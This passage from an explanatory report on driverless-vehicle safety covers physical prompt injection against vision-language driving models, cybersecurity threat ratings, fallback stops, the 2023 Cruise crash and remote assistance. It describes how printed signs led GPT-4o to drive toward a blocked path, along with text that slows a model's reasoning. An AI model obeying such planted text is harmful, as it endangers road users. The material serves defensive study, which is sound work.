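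They then printed signs and photographed them with the camera on a small robot car whose path was blocked. GPT-4o chose to go ahead in 88 percent of the photographs when the sign was on the obstacle and 92 percent when it stood to one side, compared with 4 percent when there was no sign. In one answer, the model mentioned a possible collision but then took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Another model, InternVL, was misled about half the time. The experiments did not include the other obstacle-checking software that a full-sized car would normally have.

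Distance limits such attacks. In a simulated city, *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o followed text on an object in 92 percent of cases when the object filled 13 percent of the image, but in only 8 percent when it filled 3 percent. Doubling the distance to an object cuts its area in the image to a quarter, so text that nearly always worked at 10 metres would mostly fail at 20. A car at 30 mph covers the last 10 metres in about three quarters of a second, so a car waiting at a crosswalk is an easier target than one passing at speed. Viewing the text from 60 degrees to one side lowered the success rate less, to 61 percent. Newer models and sharper cameras will probably read smaller text, which would extend the range.

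An attack can also succeed without changing the model's answer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot's model reason longer. If similar text delayed a car's decision by half a second at 25 mph, the car would travel 5.6 metres further before reacting. A strict time limit, with a simpler planner ready to take over, would prevent most of that harm.

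Self-driving cars have to obey signs like the ramp-closure notices that Waymo's cars drove past in Phoenix, so developers can't solve the problem by making the model ignore text. Chang and colleagues tested whether models could follow helpful messages and ignore misleading ones, mostly in image editing and household tasks. GPT-4o followed 65 percent of the helpful messages and 8 percent of the misleading ones, while GPT-5 followed 4 percent of the helpful messages and none of the misleading ones. Their defence uses one model to list the instructions in the scene, a second to judge whether to follow them and a third to plan. With it, GPT-5 followed 97 percent of the helpful messages and still none of the misleading ones, but a smaller model followed only 38 percent of the helpful messages.

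Running several models takes time, and the judge could be wrong about an official-looking sign. A safer design would also limit how text can affect the car's behavior. For example, a sign might be able to change the car's route, but it should not be able to cancel braking for a person in front of the car.

### How far the defences go

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway:

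minimise, over the network's weights *θ*, the average of [the maximum over *δ* of *L*(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)]

This helps most against the kinds of attack used in training, and it often reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving models built on language models. It tunes a short text placed before each question, using both misleading and ordinary scenes so that answers about the ordinary ones don't get worse.

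Certified robustness offers a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, one common method, the software classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least *p*, no perturbation smaller than *R* can change it:

*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58.

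This guarantee covers very faint changes spread over the whole image, which are the hardest kind to make in the street. Chang and colleagues use smoothing against this kind of noise. The guarantee does not cover a sticker, or even one black pixel turned white in a greyscale image, because that is a change of size 1. Other certificates cover patches up to a stated size, but mostly for single images, not for a vehicle that tracks objects and plans a path. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and the original answer may have been wrong.

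**Cross-checks between sensors** give more practical protection, but the developer must decide how the car responds when sensors disagree. If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool every sensor to hide a pedestrian but only one to create a fake obstacle. Requiring two sensors to agree before braking makes fake obstacles harder to create, but it also makes pedestrians easier to hide. Hitting a person is usually worse than stopping for nothing, which favours the first rule in a city. On a freeway, where a needless stop is also dangerous, slowing down while the sensors take more readings may be better than either rule.

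**Consistency over time** helps the car keep track of objects it has already detected. A pedestrian tracked for two seconds should not disappear from the plan because one scan misses them. But in the tests by Sato and colleagues, the first lidar's detector missed the pedestrian from 70 metres onwards, so a tracker would have had no earlier detections to use.

Maps make attacks on permanent signs much less effective, since a car with stop signs marked on its map can stop even if someone has covered one. They help less with temporary signs. If developers give the map too much weight, the car is more likely to drive into a newly closed lane.

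### Cones, paint and people in the way

Interference can also be much simpler and require no knowledge of the software. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped robotaxis run by Waymo and by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed put until someone removed the cones. Covering a sensor with paint or tape, or standing in front of the car, can also stop it.

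Stopping is a reasonable response to an unknown object on the bonnet, and it usually leads to a delay instead of a crash. But a stopped car can block a fire engine or leave a passenger stuck among hostile people. Stopping cars this way is probably a larger everyday problem for operators today than adversarial patterns or lidar spoofing, because it is cheap and works on cars in service. None of the experiments described above involved a robotaxi in commercial service.

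Someone who wants to cause a crash also has easier methods than a laser, such as dropping a stone from a bridge, which endangers human drivers too. Sato and colleagues answer that spoofing may appeal to someone who wants to discredit the technology. A pattern on a billboard could also affect every passing car with the same software, and a crash it caused might look like an ordinary fault. These are good reasons to test for such attacks before they become common, but they don't justify neglecting the use of traffic cones to disrupt vehicles.

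### What a safety case can claim about attacks

Estimating a crash rate from scenario tests requires knowing how often each scenario occurs. Operators can partly do this for crude interference by counting incidents per million miles and recording where they happen. Sophisticated attacks don't fit this method, because there may be none for years and then many in a month after someone publishes a technique. Even 300 million miles without an attack would not put an upper limit on the future rate, since the 3/*n* rule assumes a steady rate. Multiplying two sensors' failure rates to estimate how often both fail doesn't work either, because an attacker can interfere with both at once.

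A developer can instead make a claim about a stated kind of attacker. For example, it might claim that someone who has one roadside device and can affect one type of sensor cannot make the car hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have avoided. The evidence would come from track tests of the whole vehicle, in which testers who know how the defences work try to beat them. Tests with random interference are not enough, because an attacker can search for the changes that do the most damage. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which corrupts the text given to driving models that explain their reasoning, searches for damaging changes to estimate the worst case but uses single random changes in its simulated drives. Those drives therefore test accidental faults better than they test attacks.

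The developer also has to state what it assumes attackers can do, and revisit the safety claim when their capabilities change. In early 2025, a developer could have noted in its safety case that published lidar attacks had reached no further than 15 metres. Sato and colleagues then demonstrated one from 110 metres, which made the assumption out of date even though the car had not changed.

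## Cybersecurity of the vehicle, the fleet and its suppliers

Someone who breaks into a car's software, or into the servers it depends on, can work from another country and may be able to repeat the attack on every car of the same kind, whereas an attacker with a laser has to be near the car.

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee through the mobile-phone connection of its entertainment system. They disabled the transmission from miles away while a *Wired* reporter, who had agreed to the test, was driving on a highway near St. Louis. They also disabled the brakes in a parking lot. The entertainment system did not need to control the transmission or the brakes, but one chip linked it to the network that carries commands to both. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days.

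### Where an attacker could get in

The attack surface of a driverless service is every point where an attacker could insert, change or extract data. An annex to *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the vehicle cybersecurity regulation of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), lists, in seven groups, the threats that a manufacturer must consider. The table draws partly on that list. The list does not name driving maps, training data or remote assistance, but the manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk, including risks to these.

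| Part of the service | What an attacker could do there | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| In-vehicle networks | Send false brake or steering messages from a compromised unit | Separate networks; messages that prove who sent them |
| Wireless links | Enter through the phone, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth connection | Few open connections; checks on every sender |
| Update channel | Install altered software, or block an urgent repair | Signed updates; closely guarded keys |
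| Remote-assistance link | Pose as an assistant and approve a dangerous path | Authenticated, short-lived messages; limits on what an assistant can approve |
| Cloud servers | Use an employee's account to command many cars or see where passengers have been | Narrow access rights; approval by two people |
| Maps | Mark a closed road as open | Signed maps; comparison with the sensors |
| Training data | Add mislabelled recordings so that the next model ignores a certain object | Records of where data came from; tests on separately held data |
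| Depots | Plug a device into a diagnostic port, or swap a sensor | Locked ports; parts that prove their identity |
| Suppliers | Plant a flaw in a part or program before the carmaker receives it | Contracts, inspection and an inventory of software components |

Tampering with training data is especially hard to catch later. Suppose someone adds a few hundred recordings in which people carrying a certain bag have no pedestrian label. The model may still do well on every ordinary test, and the developer will then release it through the proper channel. Every later security check will pass, because those checks verify only who released the software and don't examine what the model has learned.

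### One account or key, thousands of cars

If an intruder in a depot needs an hour to tamper with one car, tampering with 4,000 would take 4,000 hours and give the staff thousands of chances to notice. An intruder who stole an update key, or took control of a server that commands the fleet, could tamper with all 4,000 after a single break-in.

In January 2025, researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described how a flaw in a Subaru staff website let them take over an employee's account. They could then unlock and start customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see where each had been over the past year. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report. The researchers could not steer or brake the cars, but the servers of a driverless service have more influence over the driving because they choose destinations, send maps and set operating limits.

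An attacker could also do damage just by stopping a fleet. Info.sk's *Autonómne vozidlá zlyhali* (2026) reports that more than a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped in evening traffic in Wuhan, some in the middle lane of an expressway. Police blamed a system failure, and nobody was hurt. There is no evidence of an attack, but an attacker who could trigger a similar failure would not need to defeat the driving software.

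Some safety features widen the attack surface. Since July 2026, the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required operators to certify that they will respond to an emergency official's electronic request within two minutes by directing their fleets away from an area. They must also have a phone line for emergency officials, staffed by people who can stop a car or have it moved. A forged request could clear robotaxis from a district, and a caller posing as a firefighter could have one moved. Two minutes leaves little time to check a request by hand, so each one needs to carry proof of who sent it.

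### Rating a forged remote-assistance message

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, sets out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which ranks possible attacks by how much harm they could do and how feasible they are. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) describes TARA's seven steps, which produce a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 and then a decision on how to treat the risk.

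Suppose a driverless car stops at a row of cones, cannot detect whether the lane beyond is open, and sends a query to a remote assistant. The assistant does not steer the car but can confirm that it may proceed. An attacker wants to forge that confirmation. The ratings in this example are invented.

In the first step, the analysts name the asset, which here is the confirmation message. Its authenticity needs protecting, meaning that the message must really come from the assistant on duty. The analysts also describe a damage scenario, which *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) defines as an adverse consequence that involves the vehicle and affects a road user. Here, the car enters a closed lane and hits a road worker. In the second step, the analysts state the threat scenario, in which someone other than the assistant gets the car to accept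 a confirmation.

The third step rates the impact. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Safety gets the highest rating, severe, because the worker could die. The privacy impact is minimal here, but it would be greater if the attacker could also watch the car's cameras.

The fourth step is to find the paths an attacker could take. The attacker could forge the message on the wireless link, or take over an assistant's account and send a message that is genuine in every technical respect.

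The fifth step uses five factors to rate how feasible each attack path is. In the standard's example scale, more points mean a harder attack. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The sixth step combines feasibility with impact to give the risk value.

| | Forging on an unprotected link | Forging on a protected link | Taking over an account | The same, with stronger controls |
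|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 4 | 19 | 1 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Risk value (severe impact) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The last step is risk treatment, in which a company avoids a risk, reduces it, shares it with someone such as an insurer, or accepts it. Here the developer first protects the link by having each confirmation carry a cryptographic proof of its sender, the car's identity, the number of the request it answers and an expiry time, so nobody can record an approval and reuse it the next day. This cuts the risk from forgery on the link to 2, but the risk from the account path stays at 5. Requiring physical login keys, and a second assistant's approval for entering coned-off lanes,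 reduces the account risk to 3.

The developer can also limit what the car does after a confirmation. If the car proceeds only at walking pace and still brakes for anyone it detects, the worst likely injury is less serious. Lowering the impact from severe to major lowers the account path's risk value to 2. But the car asked for help because it was unsure what it was seeing, so its detection may be least reliable when this protection is needed. The developer should test whether the car still detects and brakes for people in these situations before claiming the lower rating.

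The evidence would include tests showing that the car rejects altered, repeated and late messages. Testers should also use a remote assistant's working account to try to make a test car hit a dummy behind cones. ISO/SAE 21434 recommends a cybersecurity case, which is an argument, based on such results, that the system is secure enough.

The risk values are less exact than they look. If the analysts estimated that taking over an account would require up to six months instead of a week, the total would rise from 8 to 24 and the risk value would fall from 5 to 3. The impact scale also stops at severe, and one possible death is enough for that rating. An attack on 4,000 cars can therefore get the same rating as the same attack on one car, so an operator should assess fleet-wide attacks separately and hold them to a stricter limit.

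### Protecting the software and the networks

A digital signature lets a car check where an update came from. The developer runs the software *m* through a hash function *H*, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key:

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

The car holds the matching public key and installs the update only if Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*) succeeds. An attacker who steals a car gets only the public key, which cannot be used to sign updates, but one who steals the private key can forge updates that will pass the check in every car that trusts that key.

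Developers therefore keep private keys in tamper-resistant hardware and can require several people to approve each signature. Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates, uses one key on a connected server to authorise which software each car receives, and other keys, which the developer can keep offline, to authenticate the software itself. This prevents someone who breaks into the server from creating new software that the cars will accept.

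That intruder might still send an old release with a known weakness. Cars can prevent this by refusing any version older than the one installed, but this can reduce safety, since an operator may need to return to the old release quickly if the new one drives badly. One solution is to fix the weakness in the old release and sign it again under a higher version number. The operator should prepare that package in advance, since it also needs testing.

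Signing protects an update on its way to the car, and secure boot checks the software each time a computer starts. A small program that nobody can rewrite verifies the next program before running it, and each program then verifies the one after it until the driving software is running. This catches altered files but not an attack that exploits a bug in genuine software after it has started. If a computer has to check 10 gigabytes at one gigabyte per second, the check takes 10 seconds. A car at 67 mph travels about 300 metres in that time, so a second computer must be able to control the car if the first restarts on the road.

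Network separation addresses the weakness in the Jeep. On a traditional CAN bus, the shared wiring that links a car's control units, any unit can send a message and receivers cannot verify where it came from. Designers therefore separate the entertainment system from the driving controls with a gateway that passes only a short list of messages. At a hacking contest in Tokyo in January 2026, a team took full control of a Tesla entertainment system over USB. In a well-separated car, such an intruder would still have to get past the gateway to reach the driving controls. UNECE's list of threats includes an additional weak point in trucks, unprotected gateways between truck and trailer.

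Intrusion detection looks for signs that an attacker has got past the vehicle's other defences. If the brake controller normally receives 100 messages a second and suddenly receives 200, someone may be adding false ones. An attacker who first silences the real sender can keep the rate at 100, so the detector also has to check whether the commands make sense for the car's speed and surroundings.

The response to a suspected attack needs as much care as its detection, because if every alarm stopped the car, an attacker could halt a fleet by setting off alarms. A suspicious message in the entertainment system might justify only disconnecting that system, while strong evidence of false brake commands should make the car switch to a separate controller and stop.

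### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 check

Under UN Regulation 155, an approval authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which covers how the company finds and ranks risks, tests its protections, watches for attacks and responds to them. A manufacturer that passes receives a certificate valid for at most three years. It then applies for approval of each vehicle type, meaning a group of vehicles with essentially the same electronics and external connections.

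For that approval, the manufacturer submits its risk assessment, protective measures and test results. The authority or its appointed testers check these documents, then test a sample of the protections on a vehicle. This goes further than an audit of procedures, such as TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo. But the sample concentrates on risks that the manufacturer has rated as high. If the manufacturer overestimates how long an attack would take, it could rate the risk too low and the protection against that attack could go untested.

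The manufacturer's duties continue after approval. It has to monitor vehicles on the road and report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and whether its protections still work. If it doesn't, the authority can withdraw the certificate, and the manufacturer may then lose its vehicle approvals too. The management system has to cover a type until the last vehicle is out of use, perhaps decades after production ends. The legal basis for such late duties is still unclear, judging by a 2026 request for guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

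UN Regulation 156 applies a similar structure to software updates. Its original text, in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, requires the manufacturer to show which vehicles an update suits, which other systems it affects and whether it changes anything an authority approved. An identification number, readable through the car's diagnostic port, can link the installed software to its approvals. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or reach a safe state. An update that requires a skilled task, such as recalibrating a sensor, can proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control.

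The EU has applied UN Regulation 155 to new vehicle types since July 2022, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and applies to new types in Great Britain from 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance* by the security company VicOne. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the regulation, so they have to pass security requirements on to suppliers through contracts.

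The United States does not apply either regulation, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. The California DMV fills part of the gap by requiring a safety case that covers cybersecurity and a certification that the cars meet current industry standards for resisting attacks and "false vehicle control commands". For driverless cars, the operator must also monitor the communication link continuously, use a redundant network and explain what the car does if the link fails.

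### Why security evidence fits a safety case badly

A safety case is one kind of assurance case, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that the same principles apply to other properties. A security case therefore also has claims, arguments and evidence. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (Mohamad, Åström and colleagues, 2020) found that the car industry made very little use of security cases at the time.

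As with attacks on sensors, years without a break-in are weak evidence about the future, because attackers adapt. Security tests have a similar limit. If testers attack a car for six weeks and find nothing, the developer learns only that those people did not get in with that time and equipment. A better-funded team or a new technique could still succeed.

Security claims therefore need a stated attacker, as in the lidar example, and a review date. The developer can also track measures that remain useful against new attacks, such as how quickly it detects an intrusion, how long a repair takes and what share of the fleet has the repair after a day.

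One way to join the arguments is to go through the safety case and ask how an attacker could make each claim false. Robin Bloomfield, a co-creator of Assurance 2.0, and two colleagues argued for this approach in *Security-Informed Safety: If it's not secure, it's not safe* (2013), which *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) cites. In the pedestrian example, one claim was that the brakes deliver 7 m/s². UNECE's list of threats includes falsified brake settings, so that claim also needs evidence that nobody can change the settings without permission.

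Developers can also keep the safety case and the security case separate but linked. For example, the safety case relies on the assumption that no unauthorised command reaches the brakes, and the security team has to prove this in the security case. Specialists can then work separately and keep sensitive details of the defences confidential. However, the security team may learn of a flaw that undermines a safety claim, and nobody may tell the people responsible for that claim. A shared list of these assumptions, each with a named owner, reduces this risk.

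STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier, has a security version called STPA-Sec. Analysts who have found that braking a second late is dangerous also ask whether someone could cause that delay deliberately. This works well early in design, before there are specific components to attack.

### A patch that cannot wait

The arguments can still conflict after they are joined. Suppose researchers find a flaw that could let an attacker into a fleet's driving computers. Engineers can write a patch in two days, but full safety validation takes two weeks. Regulation 155 calls for repairs "within a reasonable timeframe", while Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to record that each update has passed verification and validation.

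An example with invented figures shows what the choice depends on. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles will have about 5.4 in two weeks. If the patch has a 1 percent chance of doubling that rate, releasing it early adds about 0.05 expected injury crashes. If a successful attack would cause 50 injury crashes, early release is safer when the chance of one during those two weeks is above about one in 1,000. Nobody can measure that chance, and it could rise sharply if details of the flaw leak.

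The operator may instead be able to disable the vulnerable connection or take the cars off the road until testing ends. Both cost money, and disabling remote assistance could leave cars stranded. Developers can reduce the problem beforehand by keeping communication software separate from driving software, so that a security patch rarely affects how the car drives. They can also agree on a shorter set of safety tests for urgent patches and release each patch to a few cars first. Regulation 156 does not specify which validation tests an update must pass, so it seems to allow a shorter set if the manufacturer can justify it.

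### Suppliers and the American ban

An operator may not know that its vehicles have a flaw to patch. In July 2025, PCA Cyber Security disclosed four flaws, together called PerfektBlue, in Bluetooth software that several carmakers had bought from the German supplier OpenSynergy. OpenSynergy had sent its customers patches in September 2024, but some cars still lacked them ten months later. With an inventory of software components, a carmaker could identify which vehicles contain the affected code, but it would still need a way to get the patches to them.

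A cyberattack can also halt a supplier's or vehicle maker's operations. One stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover from 1 September 2025 until a gradual restart in October, although the attackers did not take over any cars. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations. A robotaxi operator that depended on one maker for vehicles and spare sensors could lose the use of part of its fleet in such a shutdown.

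The US government also worries about suppliers that might be compelled to help an attacker. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that bans certain connected-vehicle technology from companies with close enough ties to China or Russia. The ban starts with model year 2027 for software that runs automated driving or a car's external connections, and with model year 2030 for the hardware behind those connections. The rule covers passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, which leaves out heavy trucks, and it does not ban Chinese lidars.

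The department's two main concerns were that a foreign government could order a company to hand over the data its connected cars collect about people and places, or to interfere with the cars. A test in Norway later that year showed that such interference is technically realistic. Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, found that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could reach its buses remotely for updates and diagnostics, and could in theory stop them. Ruter did not find that Yutong had misused this access. Any manufacturer with a similar update system has similar power, so the argument for the ban depends on who could compel the manufacturer.

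China's government calls the rule protectionist. Carmakers asked for more time because a single communications unit can contain parts and code from several layers of suppliers. Another objection is that a supplier's nationality is a poor indicator of the quality of its code. The Jeep and Subaru flaws did not depend on a Chinese or Russian supplier, so the ban would not have prevented either of them.

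The rule does address the risk that a supplier sends harmless software for years and then a harmful update, a risk that testing the current version does little to reduce. But the rule exempts software finished before 17 March 2026, provided that no company covered by the ban alters it afterwards. A carmaker that keeps such code can no longer accept repairs from the supplier that wrote it, so it needs its own engineers, or another supplier, who understand the code well enough to fix it.

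## Stopping safely, remote help and failures across a fleet

When a sensor fails or a road floods during testing, the safety driver takes over. A driverless car has to respond by itself, often within seconds, and engineers call this response the fallback. It normally ends in a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the remaining risk need not be minimal. The UN texts of 2026 use the more accurate term "mitigated risk condition".

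### Choosing how to stop

To detect a problem, the car's computers check one another's output, monitor for late or missing data from the sensors and brakes, and compare conditions with the limits of the ODD. The car then responds according to what still works. Cruise used a scale of five "degraded states", according to its *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024).

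| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs attention | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over and waits for a crew |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Switches to the backup and slows gradually while steering clear of places such as junctions |
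| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The scale describes the state of the car, but the best place to stop also depends on the surroundings. A car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. To pull over, a car with faulty equipment may have to cross another lane or a cycle path. In a tunnel, carrying on slowly may be safer than either.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused trouble. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, another robotaxi in Austin reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance until first responders moved it. The survey does not show how often stops go wrong, because harmless ones seldom make the news. But these incidents are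 a good reason for a safety case to include a claim about where the car stops, as well as whether it can stop.

### Brakes, steering, power and computing

A self-driving car has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault for long enough to reach a suitable place to stop. A fail-safe machine goes into a harmless state when a part fails, like a lift whose brakes clamp when the power goes off, but a moving car can't do this by switching itself off. At 65 mph, slowing gently at 2 m/s² takes about 15 seconds and 210 metres, and the car has to steer the whole way. If the nearest shoulder is a mile ahead, it may have to keep driving for more than a minute.

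Stopping safely after a failure requires a second way to perform each essential function. A typical design has two brake controllers, a steering motor with duplicate windings and electronics, and two separately protected power supplies. A second computer with access to enough sensors can stop the car if the first one fails.

An example with invented figures shows how important it is to test the backup computers. Suppose 4,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, and each computer, main or backup, fails on average once in 10,000 hours. Four main computers would then fail every day across the fleet. If the backup is working when the main computer fails, the chance that it also fails during the 15 seconds the car takes to stop is about one in 2.4 million, so the fleet would have such a double failure about once in 1,600 years.

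But a backup can fail unnoticed while the main computer is driving. If the operator tests backups every 30 days, about 1.5 percent of them will have failed at any moment, and a car will be left with no working computer about every 17 days. With daily tests, this will happen about every 500 days. Cars should therefore test their backups at every start and, where possible, while driving.

Like paired sensors, the two computers can both fail from the same cause, such as an input that crashes software running on both. The backup therefore needs different software as well as its own hardware and power.

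### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car's fallback made a serious injury worse. Cruise commissioned two investigations, both included in its filing. The engineering firm Exponent examined the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators.

At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. The Cruise car was travelling at about 18 mph and sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before it hit her. Its left front wheel then ran over her.

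Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. That is plausible, because it estimated that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It also concluded that the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is harder to reconcile with its own figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the second impact. The software therefore had about 2.1 seconds to react. Koopman adds that the car had kept accelerating while she was crossing its lane. The car's software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

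After the impact, the software inferred which part of the car had hit her from the objects it had been tracking just before. Its lidars had detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so it recorded a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind, but to take the less drastic step of stopping in the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify its position as a suitable place to stop.

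The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second and then pulled forward, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The car stopped because her body had made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Otherwise it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed, so this was a SOTIF problem.

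Koopman argues that after a detected collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already moving. Waiting would have blocked a lane for perhaps a minute. Koopman suggests that criticism of cars blocking streets may have influenced the design, and such criticism gives a company a reason to make its cars clear the lane quickly. In August, about ten Cruise robotaxis had stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach.

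### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, including some of those who then briefed NHTSA and the California DMV. None of them mentioned it in those first briefings. According to Quinn Emanuel, they played or tried to play a 45-second video and meant to let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing it clearly. NHTSA received the full video within hours. Cruise's written reports to the agency after one and ten days still left out the dragging.

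The DMV says it learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and on 2 November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead them. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) observes that its report also omits General Motors' internal discussions. In a November 2024 agreement with the US Justice Department, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, which makes the law firm's finding look too generous. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

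### Advice from a distance

In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the ADS does the driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over the wireless link and has to watch the road continuously. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) also makes this distinction. A remote assistant might confirm a proposed path around a parked truck and then monitor the car as it follows that path, as in the process that *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes.

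Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. With 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 30 mph would travel nearly 7 metres between something happening on the road and the remote driver's command arriving, even if the driver reacted instantly. The same delay makes little difference when a stopped car sends a query about whether a lane is open, provided that the car still does its own checks before moving.

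Companies set different limits on remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on replies from seven American developers and reports that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo says its staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances but have never done so on American roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

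All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A safety case therefore has to account for remote assistants' mistakes and include evidence that the car catches them.

None of the companies would disclose how often their cars request help. Markey's office wants the figure as a measure of how autonomous the cars are, but it would have some of the same flaws as disengagement counts, since a routine confirmation counts as much as a rescue. The figure is more useful for judging whether a company has enough staff.

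### When every car asks at once

The average number of remote assistants busy at one time is:

*A* = *N* × *s* / *T*

Here *N* is the number of vehicles, *s* is how long a request takes, and *T* is the average time between requests from one vehicle. With 800 vehicles and 30 seconds per request, an average of 3.3 assistants are busy if each vehicle sends a request every two hours, rising to 40 if each sends one every ten minutes.

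The operator needs more assistants than the average workload requires because requests bunch together. By a standard queueing formula, with eight assistants on the quieter day, about 2 percent of requests would have to wait.

Suppose those eight are on duty when every car starts needing help after ten minutes of driving. At first, requests arrive at 80 a minute, and the assistants can answer 16. After ten minutes, about 400 cars are stopped and waiting. The number levels off at about 640, when the few cars still driving produce only 16 requests a minute. Even if the cause disappeared at that point, the assistants would need nearly an hour to clear the queue.

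On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and switched off traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymos stopped in the middle of streets with hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in streets that were already congested. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, when a widespread power cut would have produced far fewer requests.

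The total work may not have been large. Giving a 30-second confirmation for every one of the 7,000 crossings would have taken about 58 hours. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, enough to do that work in about 50 minutes. The requests therefore probably arrived in bursts, took much longer than 30 seconds, or reached a much smaller team. Waymo's account is not detailed enough to tell which.

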